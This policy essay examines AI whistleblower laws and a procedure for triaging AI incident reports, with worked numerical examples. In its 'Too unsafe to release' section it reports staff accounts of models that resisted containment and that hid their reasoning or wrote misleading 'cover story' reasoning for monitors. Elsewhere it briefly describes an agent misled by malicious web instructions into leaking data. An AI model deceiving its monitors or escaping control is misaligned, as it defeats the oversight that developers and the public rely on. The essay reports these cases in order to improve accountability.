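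Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get approval before disclosing anything to federal authorities, and to give up any whistleblower reward. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

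In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn". In a passage quoted by LawAI, they argued that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms covering risks, to create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed.

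OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, and they disagree about whether a security memo he wrote was a reason. In a podcast interview that June, he said the memo warned that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and that he shared it with board members after a security incident. By his account, the company gave him a formal warning for this and later told him that the memo was a major reason for firing him. The stated ground was that he had leaked a document to outside researchers. OpenAI replied that his security concerns had not led to his departure.

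Outsiders cannot settle that disagreement, and a similar one arose this year. In January, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, retaliation is very hard to prove in such cases, so it matters a great deal which side has the burden of proof.

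### Who is protected now

California and the EU have since introduced protections, and Congress has considered a federal law. The table draws on *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) and the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

| | California, SB 53 | EU directive and AI Office tool | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Tool open since November 2025. Protection against retaliation for AI Act reports was due from 2 August 2026. | Still pending in August 2026 |
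| Who | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | People with a work connection to the company, including contractors and suppliers | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for developers | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | Violations of federal law, failures to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, and security lapses that could allow theft of advanced AI |
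| To whom | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to act | The company, an authority such as the AI Office, or in some cases the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a manager, or a colleague with power to act |
| How sure | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable grounds to believe | Reasonable belief |

The EU date comes from *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the law that postponed the rules for high-risk systems did not change the AI Act's general start date of 2 August. The whistleblower protection therefore presumably began on time.

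In June 2026, Senators Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical federal protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

SB 53 covers the fewest people. An earlier version included contractors, but legislators removed them when they narrowed the bill to meet objections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). But SB 53 is stricter than the federal bill on silencing agreements. The federal bill would stop a company from using a contract to take away a whistleblower's rights, while SB 53 forbids the company to make such a contract with covered staff. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* also notes this strength. The ban matters because people often don't know that an agreement is unenforceable. Sayidali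 and colleagues cite a March report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when no court would enforce them.

Both American texts have a gap in their coverage of outside evaluators. These evaluators now see some of the most sensitive evidence, as METR did at Anthropic, but they often work with developers through unpaid partnerships, and the federal bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending the bill to cover anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

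### An engineer with a suspicion

Suppose an engineer tests models for dangerous hacking ability. She remembers an internal dashboard showing that a model succeeded at 40% of the tasks, but the company's published safety report gives 15%. She did not work on the final analysis, and the company may have found a mistake and rerun the test. Her only evidence is a log that also reveals how the test works, which the company treats as a trade secret.

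**In California**, the engineer is covered because assessing this risk is her job. SB 53 protects reports of violations as well as reports of dangers. Sayidali and colleagues write that it protects safety disclosures only if the danger reaches the law's threshold for catastrophic risk, but that limit applies only to reports of dangers. The law also forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the engineer needs reasonable cause to believe that the published figure broke this rule. She does not have to argue that the model is about to hurt anyone.

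An engineer in another department who saw the same dashboard would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations. The public incident portal may not be the right place for either engineer to report, because it belongs to the Office of Emergency Services, which SB 53 does not list among the recipients of protected reports.

SB 53 bars company rules that would stop an employee from reporting to the attorney general, even if the information is secret. The employee's report would be as confidential as a developer's incident report, and officials would have to consider trade secrets before sharing it. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a US official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

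If the company then fired her, she would have to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway. This rule is designed for disputes like the two at OpenAI. But SB 53 would probably not have covered the executive dismissed in January, because product launches and children's safety seldom involve catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

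**Under EU law**, she needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true. A misreported test could breach the AI Act's duties on evaluating the most capable models. Under the directive, a report containing trade secrets is lawful if she meets its conditions, and she avoids liability if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach (European Union). Sending only the log lines that show the 40% would be safer than sending the whole test.

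According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), these protections apply only if EU law governs the employee's contract. An engineer in San Francisco can still use the AI Office's tool, but she would depend on its confidentiality. The 2016 immunity covers only disclosures to American officials. She might qualify for SEC protection if her employer had misled its shareholders. That protection has become more relevant to Anthropic's staff since the company went public.

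**The federal bill** would help her less than its broad wording suggests. Misreporting a safety test may not violate any federal law, and Gitau and colleagues note that the bill doesn't cover violations of state laws such as SB 53. She would instead have to report a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. Gitau and colleagues object that she would need to show both the danger and the poor response, and that the company could cite any response, even a cosmetic one, as a defence.

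This somewhat overstates the burden, because the bill protects anyone who *reasonably believes* that such a failure occurred. She is protected if she reasonably suspects that somebody hid a dangerous result, because hiding it is a failure to respond. The wording is more of a problem for someone who has just discovered a danger and tells a manager. The company has not yet had a chance to respond, so it would be hard for that person to reasonably believe the company had failed to. The bill could therefore give the least protection to the earliest warnings, which are usually the most useful.

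The bill also protects only a "lawful act" and has no clause on trade secrets, so the engineer would be wise to tell investigators which log to ask for without copying it. This works only if the investigators have the power to demand records and the company has not deleted the log.

Winning a case might not restore what a whistleblower lost. The bill offers reinstatement, double back pay and compensation. If she lost a year's salary of $300,000 and $2 million in shares, double back pay would come to $600,000, and she would have to argue for the shares separately. Courts have not settled how to treat shares that an employee has not fully earned, so Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly.

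Aschenbrenner would have had a stronger claim under the bill. Its clause on security lapses covers weaknesses that could let a foreign entity steal advanced AI, even if the company did not fail to respond to them.

### Company policies and outside help

In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, which included a hotline for anonymous reports. In its safety policy of the same month, Anthropic promised staff a way to report breaches of that policy anonymously. It also promised not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

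SB 53 has since made part of this compulsory. A large developer must offer covered staff an anonymous internal reporting process and send monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken to the person who made the report. It must also share the disclosures with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for any who are accused in the report.

Under SB 53, staff may use the internal process to report a concern they hold in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects only those with reasonable cause. Someone with an honest suspicion could therefore follow the company's procedure and still lack SB 53's protection if managers worked out who had sent the report. Managers often could, since perhaps only five people saw a given log. An investigator can make identification harder by requesting every test record for the quarter instead of only the relevant one.

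The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit organisation, connects staff, including those who want to stay anonymous, with lawyers who work for free, and adds AI expertise to the legal advice. A lawyer could tell the engineer whether she is covered before she reports anything. AIWI helped design the EU tool, so its praise of the tool is not independent, though it acknowledges that it cannot verify the protections in practice.

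There is little evidence on whether staff know about and trust these channels. AIWI surveyed people at the leading AI companies in 2025 and quotes two of them. One wanted a channel where "you could feel certain" that sharing information was authorised, and the other thought a dedicated channel would make whistleblowing routine. Two quotations do not show how common these views are, and both date from before the EU tool opened. A more useful survey would ask staff which channel they would use and whom it protects, because people can trust a channel without understanding it correctly.

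### "Too unsafe to release"

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that in November 2026 many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be safely released. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading "cover story" versions of it for monitors. Some staff thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. People with direct knowledge feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

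OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson also cited a delay in training a recent model.

Two dozen sources are enough to show that some staff have these doubts, but not what share of staff do. Worried staff are also more likely to talk to a reporter. The sources took a considerable risk, since neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects disclosures to the press.

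None of the official channels is well suited to employees' predictions about what a model might do. Incident forms require an event and a date. SB 53 comes closest, because its definition of catastrophic risk covers developing and using a model as well as releasing it. A covered employee could report a particular failed containment test to the attorney general, but "We can't control these models" is probably too general to count as a specific danger. The AI Office can receive such a warning but may be unable to act on it until the model is on the market.

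Under the federal bill, the dispute would be over whether the company had responded appropriately. The company could defend itself as the replies to Mills did, by pointing to new requirements and a delay. The employee would have to explain why it was reasonable to think these were inadequate.

We think it would be more useful to record such a judgement as a formal disagreement, though none of these laws provides for this. The employee would name the model, the test result behind the concern and the evidence that would change their mind. The board and an outside evaluator would receive this record before the release decision, and management would have to answer it in writing.

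Without such a channel, resigning may be the most effective way for staff to be heard. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites reporting that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a major reason for Senate talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill. But someone who resigns no longer has access to new evidence, and the company loses a person who was willing to object.

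### How wide should a channel be?

There are good reasons to limit who can report and what. An employee might invent an accusation to hurt a rival. A report could leak details of a dangerous model to a competitor or a foreign government. And a small office could receive more vague worries than it can investigate.

Overload is probably less likely here than it was for curl, because far fewer people can use the channel. Suppose 10,000 people were eligible to use the AI Office's tool and 1% of them filed a report each year. Each of the three staff who receive the reports would get about 33 a year, which leaves six or seven working days per report. The real number of eligible people may be much larger, since the tool also accepts reports from suppliers. Members of the public have a separate complaints form, which is not anonymous, according to Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints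 tool for AI Act*.

Monetary awards could change how many people report. The federal bill offers none (National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*), unlike the SEC's program. Awards might compensate staff for risking their shares, but they could also attract weaker reports.

National Law Review argues for channels that accept even potential violations. A stronger reason for doing so is that people inside a company often see only part of a problem. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a company misreported a certain test, so the odds are 1 to 19. Several colleagues each notice something odd that would be three times as likely if the company had misreported it. After *n* such reports, the odds are

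$$\frac{3^n}{19}$$

One report raises the probability from 5% to 14%, which would not justify accusing anyone. Three reports raise it to 59%. If each person had needed strong evidence to report, the channel would have received none of these reports. At OpenAI, the people dealing with the overloaded service in July did not connect the overload with an agent that another team had seen online in May.

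The calculation assumes that the colleagues noticed different things independently. The form should have each person separate what they saw from what others told them, to guard against circular reporting.

The risks of leaks and malicious reports are better reasons to limit who can see a report than to limit who can send one. The form can accept a suspicion without documents, and a few investigators can then obtain the records under secure conditions and check them before naming a suspect. None of the three standards would protect someone who knowingly makes a false accusation, because that person has no reasonable belief that it is true.

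### Answering the person who reports

A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA may want immunity, but an engineer who reports a suspicion at an AI company has done nothing wrong. She wants to keep her job and find out whether she was right. If nobody answers her, she may conclude that nobody read the report, and either give up or take her suspicion to a journalist.

The EU tool sets the clearest timetable. The AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within 14 whether the case falls within its powers. It has three months, or six in exceptional cases, to give feedback on what it has done. SB 53 requires large developers to give monthly updates but sets no deadline for the attorney general.

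An acknowledgement takes little effort, but it should mean that a person has read the report. Asking one specific question would show this, such as what date the engineer saw the dashboard. She also needs a named contact outside her management chain, so she does not have to explain technical evidence to a new person each time. This can work even if she stays anonymous. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* has a secure inbox where people can answer follow-up questions without revealing who they are.

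Investigators should give the employee reasons for the outcome that she can compare with what she saw. She learns very little from "We found no violation." They could instead explain that the first run counted some tasks twice, that the company reran the test, and that they checked both logs. If she already had access to the test, they can tell her more than they could tell the public. If the company no longer has the first log, they should tell her that the case is unresolved for lack of data, because "no violation" would suggest that they had cleared the company.

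The engineer also needs a way to appeal, especially if the office rejects most of what it receives, as AARO did when it invited only seven of 262 contacts to an interview. A reviewer who had no part in the first decision could reread the file and any new evidence. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill gives her a right to such a review. As a partial substitute, the EU directive can protect someone who goes public after an authority fails to take appropriate action in time. An appeal would usually be better for the company too, because it could correct a mistake before the engineer felt she had to go to the press.

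## A triage procedure for AI reports, worked through with numbers

An office can reconsider a decision on appeal only if it has kept the evidence and written down its reasons from the day the report arrived. Sidhu and colleagues' list of open problems includes whether and how AI organisations should standardise their triage. The procedure below is one possible answer, inferred mostly from the cases in earlier sections. Its dollar amounts are invented.

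1. **Intake.** The office gives the report a number and asks what happened before asking what the reporter thinks it means. Reporters mark each date and figure as known, estimated or unknown, as Sidhu and colleagues suggest.
2. **Preservation.** On the same day, the office asks the developer to keep the logs.
3. **Grading.** Staff grade how credible the report is and, separately, how severe the harm could be.
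4. **Investigation.** Investigators take the reports that are worth the cost of looking into.
5. **Closure.** A label records what the evidence showed, or that there was too little of it.
6. **Reply.** The reporter learns the outcome and the reason for it.
7. **Reopening.** New evidence or a review date brings the file back.

Preserving records comes before grading the report because nobody knows yet which records will matter. Suppose an agent emails a client's data to a stranger. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* divides possible causes into system factors (such as poor filtering of what the agent reads), contextual factors (such as a web page containing malicious instructions) and cognitive errors (such as misunderstanding the request). Checking for all three requires the system's documentation, the content of the page and the agent's activity log, including its written reasoning. A developer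 that kept only the final email could not distinguish between these causes.

### What kind of office this is

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and described any reporting system in terms of seven choices. The procedure in this section would suit an office that made those choices as follows.

| Dimension | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
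| Policy goal | Learning about safety, not accountability | People are reluctant to report to a body that may fine them |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, staff, researchers and developers report to a public body that does not regulate AI | Each group sees different incidents |
| Type of incident | Safety, meaning harm that AI systems do to others | Attacks on AI systems, and violations of rights, may need different handling |
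| Level of risk | Near misses as well as harm | Near misses are much more common |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Legal reporting duties can run alongside |
| Anonymity | Confidential | Investigators can still ask questions |
| Action afterwards | Sharing lessons and publishing outcomes | Fines would deter reports |

Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals require opposite designs. They also warn that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad, which is a reason to have an organization other than a regulator run the system.

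Voluntary reporting is the riskiest of these choices. NASA runs a system for railways modelled on its aviation one, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined. Ordinary users may not report to a public office either. In a European poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the shop or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency. The office would therefore need developers to pass on users' reports. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, with an independent body to investigate the most significant incidents.

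### When a report is worth investigating

Let *x* be the chance that a particular report is real, *C* the cost of investigating it, and *L* the loss that an investigation would avoid if it is real. Investigating avoids *xL* on average and costs *C*, so it is worthwhile when

$$x > \frac{C}{L}$$

Doctors face a similar decision when they are unsure of a diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic model, in which a doctor treats once the probability of disease exceeds the point at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. That point varies widely. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

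*L* covers only the harm that an investigation can still prevent. If a fault would do $1 million of further damage, and an investigation has a 10% chance of getting it fixed in time, *L* is $100,000. A terrible event that cannot happen again may have a small *L*, though the office may have other reasons to investigate it, such as a duty to the victims.

In the earlier example, triage flagged about 543 of 10,000 reports, and 8.3% of those were real. If an investigation costs $4,000 and *L* is $100,000, the threshold is 4%. The flagged reports exceed it, but the unsorted queue (0.5% real) and the dismissed reports (about 0.05% real) fall below it.

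Triage also costs money, so it needs a threshold of its own. Pauker and Kassirer added one for ordering a test before deciding on treatment, which *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* applies to tuberculosis. If triage costs *c* per report, flags a share *s* of real reports and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, it is worth running when

$$x > \frac{c + fC}{s(L-C) + fC}$$

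With *c* at $50, *s* at 90% and *f* at 5%, this comes to 0.29%. The queue's 0.5% is above that, so triaging every report makes sense, even though investigating them all would be wasteful. Triage costs $500,000 and the investigations that follow cost about $2.2 million, and together they avoid $4.5 million of losses. Investigating all 10,000 reports would cost $40 million and avoid $5 million of losses.

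If logs are missing, triage staff have less information and may wrongly flag more of the false reports. If they flag 15% of them, investigators receive about 1,538 files, of which 2.9% are real. That is below the 4% threshold, so the average flagged report is no longer worth investigating, even though the number of real incidents hasn't changed.

### Severe but doubtful, or likely but trivial

Suppose one report says that an agent sent its operator's passwords to an outside server. The evidence is a cropped screenshot, and staff think the report is 2% likely to be real, but investigating it could prevent a $5 million loss. Another report, with a complete transcript, says that a shopping assistant quoted the wrong delivery date. This report is 90% likely to be real, and fixing the fault would save $2,000.

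Investigating the first report avoids an average loss of $100,000, and investigating the second avoids $1,800. If each investigation costs $4,000, the office should investigate only the first, even if it were certain that the second was true. An office that ranked reports by credibility alone would do the opposite. The table shows the average loss avoided for other combinations, with the ones worth investigating in bold.

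| Loss avoided if real | 0.1% likely | 1% likely | 10% likely | 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $2 | $20 | $200 | $1,600 |
| $100,000 | $100 | $1,000 | **$10,000** | **$80,000** |
| $5 million | **$5,000** | **$50,000** | **$500,000** | **$4 million** |

A single combined score would hide these differences, so the office needs two grades, much as GEIPAN scores consistency and strangeness separately. If the office has too few investigators to cover all the bold cells, they can start with the reports where each dollar spent on investigation avoids the most loss.

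Reports that are trivial on their own can matter together. If each report of a wrong delivery date is worth $450, the ninth report of the same fault brings the total above $4,000, and one investigation can deal with all nine. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) used ten cases to test a set of rules for referring incidents to international authorities, and found that grouping made a large difference. In one case, people used xAI's Grok to make about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak. A single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, but the pattern rated 4 or 5. Staff should therefore link reports with a shared cause before they apply the threshold.

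Gomez and colleagues also refer three kinds of event immediately, even if no one has been hurt: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of a model. They borrow the idea from international health rules, which require countries to report even one case of smallpox. Arguing over the exact size of *L* would waste time for such events.

Some harms have no starting date and would never reach the queue as distinct events, so a triage desk can't do much with them. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. They suggest monitoring the rate of such harms and acting when it changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses.

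### How people can exploit the rule

The threshold rule rewards exaggeration. A report with a 0.05% chance of being real is worth about $53 if the loss is $100,000. If the sender adds that the fault "could shut down a hospital network", and staff raise the loss to $10 million, the same report is worth about $5,300 and is investigated. If 1,000 senders of dismissed reports learned to do this, the office would spend $4 million on investigations and find an average of 0.5 real cases.

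Having someone other than the reporter grade severity solves part of the problem. *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports* (2025) describes a radiation oncology department in which a weekly panel of physicists, physicians and other specialists scored each report from 0 to 4. An AI office could base its grade on records of what the system had permission to do. If an agent could only read one calendar, a report that it shut down a hospital is very unlikely to be true.

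Staff also need to multiply each loss by the probability that the report describes a fault that could cause it. A report may be 50% likely to describe a real fault but only 0.01% likely to describe one that endangers a hospital. Multiplying the hospital's losses by 50% would overstate the report's value by a factor of 5,000.

The office shouldn't ignore severe claims that come without evidence, because a frightened witness and someone who is exaggerating can write the same sentence. A $50 check of the session log will often tell them apart.

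### Auditing the dismissals

Triage dismissed about 9,458 reports, 5 of them real. The office doesn't know how many real reports it dismissed and has to estimate the number from a sample. Lawyers have a similar problem when software sorts documents for a lawsuit. They use the term *elusion* for the share of documents in the unread pile that are relevant.

If a random sample of *n* dismissed reports contains no real case, the true share could still be as high as

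$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

with 95% confidence. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this limit for drug trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. A common shortcut is 3/*n*.

| Dismissed reports read, none real | Upper limit on the share missed | Missed cases among 9,458 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 1% | about 95 |
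| 2,399 | about 0.12% | about 12 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 9 |

The middle row uses a sample size that became popular with lawyers. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), it is the sample needed to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. That margin would be useless here, because 2% of the dismissed pile is 189 reports, almost four times the number of real cases in the whole queue. But if a sample of that size contains no real cases, it estimates elusion much more precisely than that.

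A clean audit of 300 dismissed reports is very weak evidence that triage caught the real cases. The upper limit on missed cases is 95, which is higher than the 50 real cases the office received, so the audit can't rule out that triage missed every one. The clerk in the first example who dismissed all 10,000 reports unread would pass such an audit about 22% of the time. A triage team that missed 20 of the 50 would pass about 53% of the time.

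This happens because real cases are rare, so a small sample will probably contain none whether triage is good or bad. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* gives an example from liver cancer research. A screen had found 981 candidate markers that seemed absent from healthy tissue. After the researchers allowed for the small number of healthy samples, the evidence supported absence for only 8.

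Sampling by severity makes better use of the auditors' time. Suppose 400 of the dismissed reports describe something that would be severe if true. A random sample of 300 dismissed reports would include only about 13 of them. If the auditors found no wrongly dismissed reports among those 13, the upper limit on the error rate for severe reports would still be about 21%, or more than 80 missed cases. Reading all 400 would show how many severe cases were missed, and a small random sample could cover the rest. Grouping reports before sampling can also make an overall estimate more precise. *Bayesian Stratified Sampling to Assess Corpus Utility* reports a substantially tighter estimate from 200 government documents, grouped by their visible characteristics, than an ungrouped sample could have given.

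These limits hold only if auditors recognise a real case when they read one. If they apply the same rule to the same evidence as the triage staff, they will miss the same cases. They need the session logs, which is another reason to preserve logs for reports that look worthless.

Planting known incidents in the queue, as described earlier, is a test that takes less work. If triage flags all of 100 planted reports, it probably misses no more than 3% of cases like them. But the office can only plant the kinds of incident it already knows about, so it still has to read some of the real reports that triage dismissed to look for new kinds.

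### Who decides to report

The arithmetic so far takes the queue as given. Let *h* be the chance that the office acts on a report, *V* what that is worth to the reporter, *r* the chance of a penalty such as public ridicule, and *K* what the penalty would cost. A person who weighs only these things will report if

$$hV > rK$$

This is a model, not a finding, and both of the people in the table are invented.

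| | Senior engineer | Anonymous hobbyist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the office acts (*h*) | 30% | 5% |
| Value of that to the reporter (*V*) | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected gain (*hV*) | $6,000 | $100 |
| Cost of ridicule (*K*) | $50,000 | $200 |
| Stops reporting when the chance of ridicule passes | 12% | 50% |

The engineer has much more to gain from reporting than the hobbyist, but even more to lose. If the office starts mocking bad reports and the chance of ridicule rises from 10% to 30%, the engineer stops reporting and the hobbyist continues. When most professionals stopped reporting in the earlier example, the predictive value fell from 8.3% to 4.1%. With a threshold of 4%, investigations would barely be worth their cost. If the office then cut back on investigations, *h* would fall and more professionals would stop reporting.

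The order depends on the numbers. An engineer about to retire might lose only $5,000 from ridicule and would report even if ridicule were certain. People also report out of duty, which the model can include only by raising *V*.

Some evidence suggests that penalties affect whether people report. In one survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. They also cite research in which people still feared reprisal even when reporting was anonymous. Neither result shows that established professionals stop reporting first. An office could test that by tracking each group's share of reports before and after it changes how it treats mistaken reports.

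In the model, confidentiality helps the engineer more than a better hearing does. Raising *h* from 30% to 45% moves the engineer's limit from 12% to 18%. Keeping the engineer's name out of the public record cuts the cost of ridicule to $10,000, which moves the limit to 60%. A prompt reply with reasons can also raise the *h* that reporters expect.

### Closing and reopening a file

Suppose the 543 investigations end with 40 real incidents confirmed, 398 reports traced to something else and 105 that nobody can decide. Four rules would keep these results honest:

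1. **Evidence from the case.** Investigators can mark a report as resolved only if they cite something specific to it, such as a log entry.
2. **A separate label for missing data.** The 105 undecided reports are unresolved for lack of data, and the file lists what is missing.
3. **A second reader.** Somebody else reads the evidence before seeing the first reader's conclusion.
4. **A review date.** Every unresolved file has one, and it falls before the developer is due to delete the logs.

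The second rule matters because the 105 undecided reports include 5 of the 45 real cases that triage flagged. An undecided report is therefore about 90 times as likely to be real as one that triage dismissed. The undecided reports are worth keeping and searching, like those in AARO's active archive. The 9,458 dismissed reports need their own label, such as "closed without investigation", because nobody has established what happened in them.

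If one reader wrongly closes 10% of real cases, investigators will miss 4 or 5 of the 45. A second reader with the same error rate would reduce that to less than one if their mistakes were independent. Two people with the same training may miss the same cases, so the second reader should come from another team where possible. Reading all the dismissed reports twice would take too much time, but the office can do it for the 400 severe ones.

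Staff can also use the threshold rule to decide when to reopen a file. A dismissed report has about a 0.05% chance of being real. To reach the 4% threshold, new evidence would have to be about 79 times as likely if the report were real as if it were false. If the loss at stake is $5 million, the threshold is only 0.08%, and evidence 1.5 times as likely would be enough. One similar report from an unconnected user could therefore justify reopening a severe case, but staff should usually wait for a log or a confirmed bug before reopening a minor one.

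The reopened file keeps its number and old label, and records the date and reason for each change. Sidhu and colleagues recommend linking initial, follow-up and final reports in this way, and storing logs so anyone can detect later alterations.

### A flood of false reports

Now suppose that 5,000 false reports arrive in a week, all claiming that the same model stole its users' passwords. If triage wrongly flags 5% of them, investigators get 250 extra files and the predictive value falls to 5.7%, which the office can manage. If the senders have studied the form and triage flags half of their reports, investigators get 2,500 extra files and the predictive value falls to 1.5%. Investigating the extra files one by one would cost $10 million.

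Grouping prevents most of this damage. The 5,000 reports name the same model and failure, so they become one entry with one investigation. Software can also check with the developer whether each session exists. Attackers could run real sessions and coach the model into saying something alarming, but the log would show the coaching.

The office should not delete the group, because a faulty update could also produce thousands of similar, honest reports within days. Even if 30 randomly chosen reports all turned out to be fake, up to 9.5% of the group, or about 475 reports, could still be genuine. Checking every session with software is safer. Sidhu and colleagues would forbid any filter from hiding high-severity alerts or new kinds of anomaly, and grouping is consistent with that rule as long as staff can open every report in the group.

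A flood might also be a distraction from something else. Keeping some investigators on the ordinary queue throughout would limit that risk. The procedure works less well against a patient attacker who sends 20 varied and plausible reports a week, because the reports would share no obvious pattern and each would cost $4,000.

### A report about the office itself

Suppose a former employee writes that the office suppressed a severe report to protect a developer. If the claim is true, exposing it would avoid a $1 million loss, so the threshold is 0.4%. Staff who trust their colleagues might honestly put the chance at 0.3% and close the file, even if an outsider would say 5%. The threshold rule doesn't protect against biased estimates when the people estimating *x* have an interest in the answer.

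A current dispute shows why it matters who can close a severe case. Lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police about the alleged shooter (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies this, and the allegations are not evidence that it happened. Even so, an office can avoid such suspicions by keeping staff who handle public relations or politics out of decisions on individual reports.

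Gomez and colleagues included what appears to be the same case among their ten, but their rules discarded it at the first question, which is whether AI helped to cause the harm. The AI system was only a possible way of detecting the danger. Starting with that question may be reasonable for deciding which incidents need an international response. But an office that did the same would also discard most complaints about its own conduct, since those concern human failures such as burying a report.

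Reports about the office therefore need a separate route that does not depend on anyone's estimate. The form could have a box for complaints about the office, its staff or its funders, and ticking it would send the report to an outside reviewer, such as an inspector general. Some people would tick it just to get more attention. If 2% of the 10,000 did, sorting those 200 reports would cost $10,000. The reviewer would need access to the office's logs without asking permission, and the intake software should send the reviewer a copy of the report before anyone in the office can open it.
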